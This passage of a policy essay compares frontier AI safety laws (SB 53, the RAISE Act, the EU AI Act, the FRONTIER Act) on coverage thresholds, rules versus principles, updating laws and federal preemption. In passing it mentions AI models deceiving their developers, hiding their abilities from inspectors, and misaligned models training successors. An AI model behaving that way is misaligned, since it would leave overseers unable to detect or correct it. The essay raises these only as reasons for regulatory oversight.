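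| Rule | Giant | Start-up | Distiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | All duties | Basic model reports and incident reports, with no civil penalty | Probably none |
| EU AI Act, for models offered in the EU | All duties | All duties | Lighter duties only, unless officials designate the model |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | All duties | All duties | None |
| FRONTIER Act | All duties, including outside verification | Basic duties until its revenue over three years passes $50 million | None |

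The states' treatment of the start-up is hard to defend. The start-up doesn't have to write a safety framework, although it trained its model with twice the computing power that qualifies a company as a frontier developer. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay written before the bill passed, points out that a large model isn't safer because a lean start-up trained it. The exemption helps new competitors, but a company that spends $2 billion a year on research can afford to write a safety framework.

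The states' revenue test also lags, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew at a similar rate, rising about twelvefold in the year to September 2026.

Anthropic's proposal covers the start-up because a company qualifies through either AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion. Anthropic would gain from rules that constrained a well-funded competitor, but the proposal is right to cover this company. In 2025 Anthropic suggested a lower revenue cut-off of around $100 million and wanted governments to review the figures periodically. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer counts as large only if it meets both a revenue and a spending threshold, so a laboratory that sold nothing would never qualify, however much it spent.

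Whether the rules should cover a company that distills small models from larger ones depends on what its models can do. A small model that had acquired most of a larger one's ability to design pathogens would be dangerous even if it took little computing to train. European officials could designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but they would have to find out about it first. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, but a text much closer to California's law has since replaced it.

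The version of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives deals with distillation only in emergencies. If the Commerce Secretary suspended a dangerous model, the order would extend to later models trained largely on its outputs. However, it would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted together with them. A distiller acting independently would probably be free to continue. It may be more practical to require the original developer to watch for customers who collect its model's outputs in bulk.

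The same tests can also cover companies needlessly. If the distiller used 1.2 × 10^25 operations for its next model, it would face all the EU duties for the most capable models, even though the giant's model took more than 80 times as much computing. European officials could waive those duties, but the distiller would have to persuade them first.

*More on SB 53* raises a concern about a different group, the roughly 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million, because California counts all of a company's revenue, not just revenue from AI. But a bank or a retailer would be affected only if it trained a frontier model itself, and it would then create the same risks as an AI company. The essay also warns that companies may stay small to avoid a threshold, as some French firms do to stay below 50 employees, but an AI company seems unlikely to turn away customers to avoid writing a safety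 plan.

It is less certain whether SB 53 applies to a bank that adapts someone else's large model. According to the essay, the law places no duties on the bank. A reader objected that the law adds the computing used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning. The essay's reading seems better, because the developer must have used the computing itself, but legislators could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the law.

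### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would avoid many of these problems by basing coverage on the company. Their sample wording in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) covers anyone who spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a calendar year on developing general-purpose AI. That would include the giant and the start-up but not the distiller.

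Some argue that training compute is a poor and worsening guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers when it had more computing time per question. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A developer can also run dozens of small models together as one powerful system.

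Training compute is also becoming harder to count. A developer might generate synthetic training data with another model, or abandon a training run halfway and start again, and legislators would have to decide whether that computing counts. A covered model might also design a more efficient successor that stays under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators could settle each of these questions. But different states might settle them differently, and companies would have an incentive to keep their models just below the threshold. This matters less for the giant's main model, which is at ten times the states' threshold, than for its smaller models.

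Legislators could instead apply the law to models with specific dangerous abilities, such as the ability to deceive their developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be worse because it would give developers another reason not to look for problems.

One argument for regulating frontier developers as whole companies, rather than model by model, is that they resemble banks. US regulators approve drugs one at a time, and a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a bank's products can become risky overnight if its procedures fail, so regulators supervise the whole bank. Similarly, an AI developer could let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, hire a saboteur, or use a misaligned model to train its successors, and a report on a single model might mention none of this.

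Supervising the company would also make it less important to define when a model is "new". SB 53 requires a report whenever a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, and developers change their models constantly. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities found in any of its models, and report separately before a decision likely to add substantial risk.

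One objection is that a company could avoid the rules by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers, any attempt to do this would be obvious. They have less to say about dangerous abilities spreading to companies far behind the frontier. Strict limits on who may possess models with these abilities would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They recommend making critical infrastructure more resilient, but admit they don't have "any very good answer".

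SB 53 already combines model-based and company-based regulation. Training a large model brings a company under the law, but the company's framework must also cover its governance and internal use of models. For the three invented developers, it works best to keep a compute threshold and apply the heavy duties to any company that is large by either revenue or spending, though the distiller would still need a different kind of rule.

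### Rules and principles

A rule specifies exactly what a developer must do, such as run a named test before each release. A principle states an aim, such as making AI systems safe and secure, and leaves the method to the developer. Rules go out of date, while principles leave companies unsure what the law requires. Principles also cost more to enforce, according to Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) in *From Principles to Rules*.

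Legislators can combine precise rules with general principles. Reporting deadlines and the duty to keep test records can be precise rules from the start, because writing them doesn't require an understanding of deception in AI models. For now, a principle is better than a precise rule for judging whether a developer has tested for deception thoroughly enough.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. The law would then probably become more specific over time. The proposal depends on seven assumptions:

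- The risks are poorly understood and changing quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

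If these assumptions are wrong, they accept that more detailed rules might be better. Most of the assumptions still look right in late 2026, but the ones about incentives and expertise make the plan risky. A company with the wrong incentives will interpret a principle in its own favour, and a regulator without expertise may not notice. The plan therefore depends on close oversight. Without it, companies would decide for themselves what the principle meant, as Waldman found with privacy law.

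SB 53 sets no principle that a weak framework would violate, and it does not provide close oversight. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI, which complies by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its precautions in general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to make the company match its competitors.

The FRONTIER Act is closer to what Schuett and colleagues proposed, because licensed verifiers would hold the largest developers to the principle that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. But this principle could be very lenient. If a model had a 10% chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster, the expected harm would be $100 billion, and a verifier who expected $200 billion in benefits could approve the model. The company and its customers might receive most of those benefits while other people bore the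 risk. A better principle would also cap the probability of a catastrophe, whatever the benefits.

### Inspecting nursing homes

In *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), a comparison of nursing-home inspection in Australia and the United States, John and Valerie Braithwaite found that broad standards produced more consistent decisions than precise rules, contrary to what lawyers usually expect. Australian inspectors rated homes against 31 broad standards, including whether the home felt homelike. American inspectors had more than 500 federal rules, many of them highly specific. When people independently rated the same home, their ratings agreed more closely in Australia.

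The Braithwaites argued that nobody could properly check 500 rules in one visit. Each American inspector concentrated on some and neglected others, so two inspectors could visit the same home and report different violations. The Australians could keep all 31 standards in mind. They also talked to residents and staff, and discussed their ratings as a team before settling on them.

The two countries in the study differed in much more than the number of standards, including how inspectors worked and how likely homes were to fight them in court, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the standards. Inspectors can also agree with each other and still be wrong.

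Frontier AI differs from nursing homes in ways that probably favour more detailed rules. An inspector can see whether a home is clean and ask a resident how the staff treat her, but can't tell by looking whether a model is hiding what it can do. Inspectors also visited many homes, which helped them develop a shared sense of good care. AI regulators will develop a similar sense of good practice more slowly because there are only a handful of developers.

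The study still gives good reason to doubt that adding rules will make enforcement more predictable. But it does little to support leaving companies alone with a few vague standards, because the Australian standards worked when applied by inspectors who visited the homes.

### Keeping the rules up to date

Legislators can give an agency rulemaking authority, schedule regular reviews or set an expiry date. Each can leave a law outdated or give industry a chance to weaken it.

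Bullock considers rulemaking the main advantage of a federal law. He was writing about the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft that would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. The Illinois act gives its agency no explicit power to define a good audit and relies instead on "generally accepted" standards, of which the field has hardly any. New York's financial regulator can make rules, but Bullock doubts it could supervise Californian software companies as rigorously as the federal government could.

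An agency can also leave its powers unused. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. The opposite danger is capture, in which the agency actively writes rules, but to suit the companies. Public consultation helps somewhat, although the companies will have the most staff to take part and the most knowledge of the models.

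Scheduled reviews make it harder for officials to forget about a rule. The FRONTIER Act would require a review of the minimum standards for frameworks every year and of the coverage thresholds every two years, but the agency could only raise the thresholds. That restriction makes sense if cheaper chips bring harmless companies under the rules, but not if better algorithms let developers achieve the same abilities with less computing. If the computing needed for a dangerous ability falls by two-thirds a year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and the agency couldn't lower the threshold to cover it.

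A review that ends in a recommendation is even weaker, because legislators can ignore it. California already has one for SB 53's main definitions, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft would have started another in 2028.

An expiry date forces legislators to act if they want to keep a law, so it also gives opponents an easy way to end the law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies that share information about hacking, lapsed in September 2025 because Congress didn't renew it in time. Congress revived it only temporarily that November.

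Expiry dates suit emergency powers better. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could provisionally suspend a model for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new written finding that the danger was still imminent. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. However, the courts could not review a provisional order on ordinary grounds until a final one replaced it. Under these limits, the government would have had to explain its June order against Anthropic much sooner and more fully than it did.

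### Does a patchwork add anything?

Supporters of a single federal law say that the patchwork of state laws is burdensome. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, almost all of it extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

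Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, has a better argument about conflicts between laws. At a December 1 debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he pointed out that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He added that inconsistent laws are hardest on small businesses.

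These arguments apply weakly to frontier developers. Nearly all of the 131 laws concern other uses of AI, and only three states have frontier safety laws. The three laws' definitions are almost identical, and where the laws differ, a developer can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest, for example by reporting every incident within 72 hours. In the experiment with Dutch regulators, conflicting demands did more harm than the number of forums, and these three laws have few open conflicts.

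More states may follow, though passing such laws isn't easy. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill with thresholds like California's. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to try again.

Overlapping state laws do more to hold developers accountable when they differ. Illinois's audit will produce a report that California officials can read, and New York's office can ask for information that California's can't. Repeating the same reporting duty in three states adds some work but catches very little that one state's law would miss. All three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so California's narrow reading of the attack on Hugging Face would leave the same gap in each.

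### What preemption would remove

The June draft would have banned states for three years from "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock thought it contained the best federal safety framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good as written. He expected courts to apply the ban to any law that developers could obey only by changing how they built their models. The ban would then cover a Texas law against developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly many state laws on chatbots for children.

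He worried even more about laws that states had not yet written. Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call (2026) that the draft would turn a floor for state laws into a "federal ceiling". In June, 203 state legislators signed a letter against the three-year ban, and Fiefia has said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Some conservatives in Congress agreed. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

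The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would override less state law. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. General laws would survive, so California could still pursue its case against OpenAI. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive too, because the FRONTIER Act doesn't list that subject.

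In return, developers would have to meet federal minimum standards of a kind no state has. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue over violations. Developers would then have one set of duties and several possible enforcers, which avoids most of the burden of a patchwork of state laws without leaving enforcement to one federal agency.

The bill's timing is a serious flaw. Its ban on state laws has no separate start date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework and arrange an audit. In the meantime, California could not enforce its own framework requirement. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to leave state laws in place until the federal replacements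 were ready. The ban also has no expiry date, unlike the one in the June draft, so states could not impose their own duties if a later administration enforced the federal law weakly.

On November 19, Trahan proposed a different approach, "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, has not agreed to the changes and that she may go ahead without him. Obernolte hopes to pass an AI bill before Democrats take over the House on January 3, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

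A federal floor would let states respond to dangers that Congress missed, but it would not give Schruers the single national standard he wants. Someone would also have to decide which laws were more protective, and Trahan has not yet released the bill's full text. For example, federal law might require a short incident report within 72 hours, while a state might allow 15 days but require the root cause and test records. The state's report would arrive later but be much more useful. A court that compared only the deadlines would strike down the state law, so the bill should let states add to the federal report without having to prove that their whole law is stricter.
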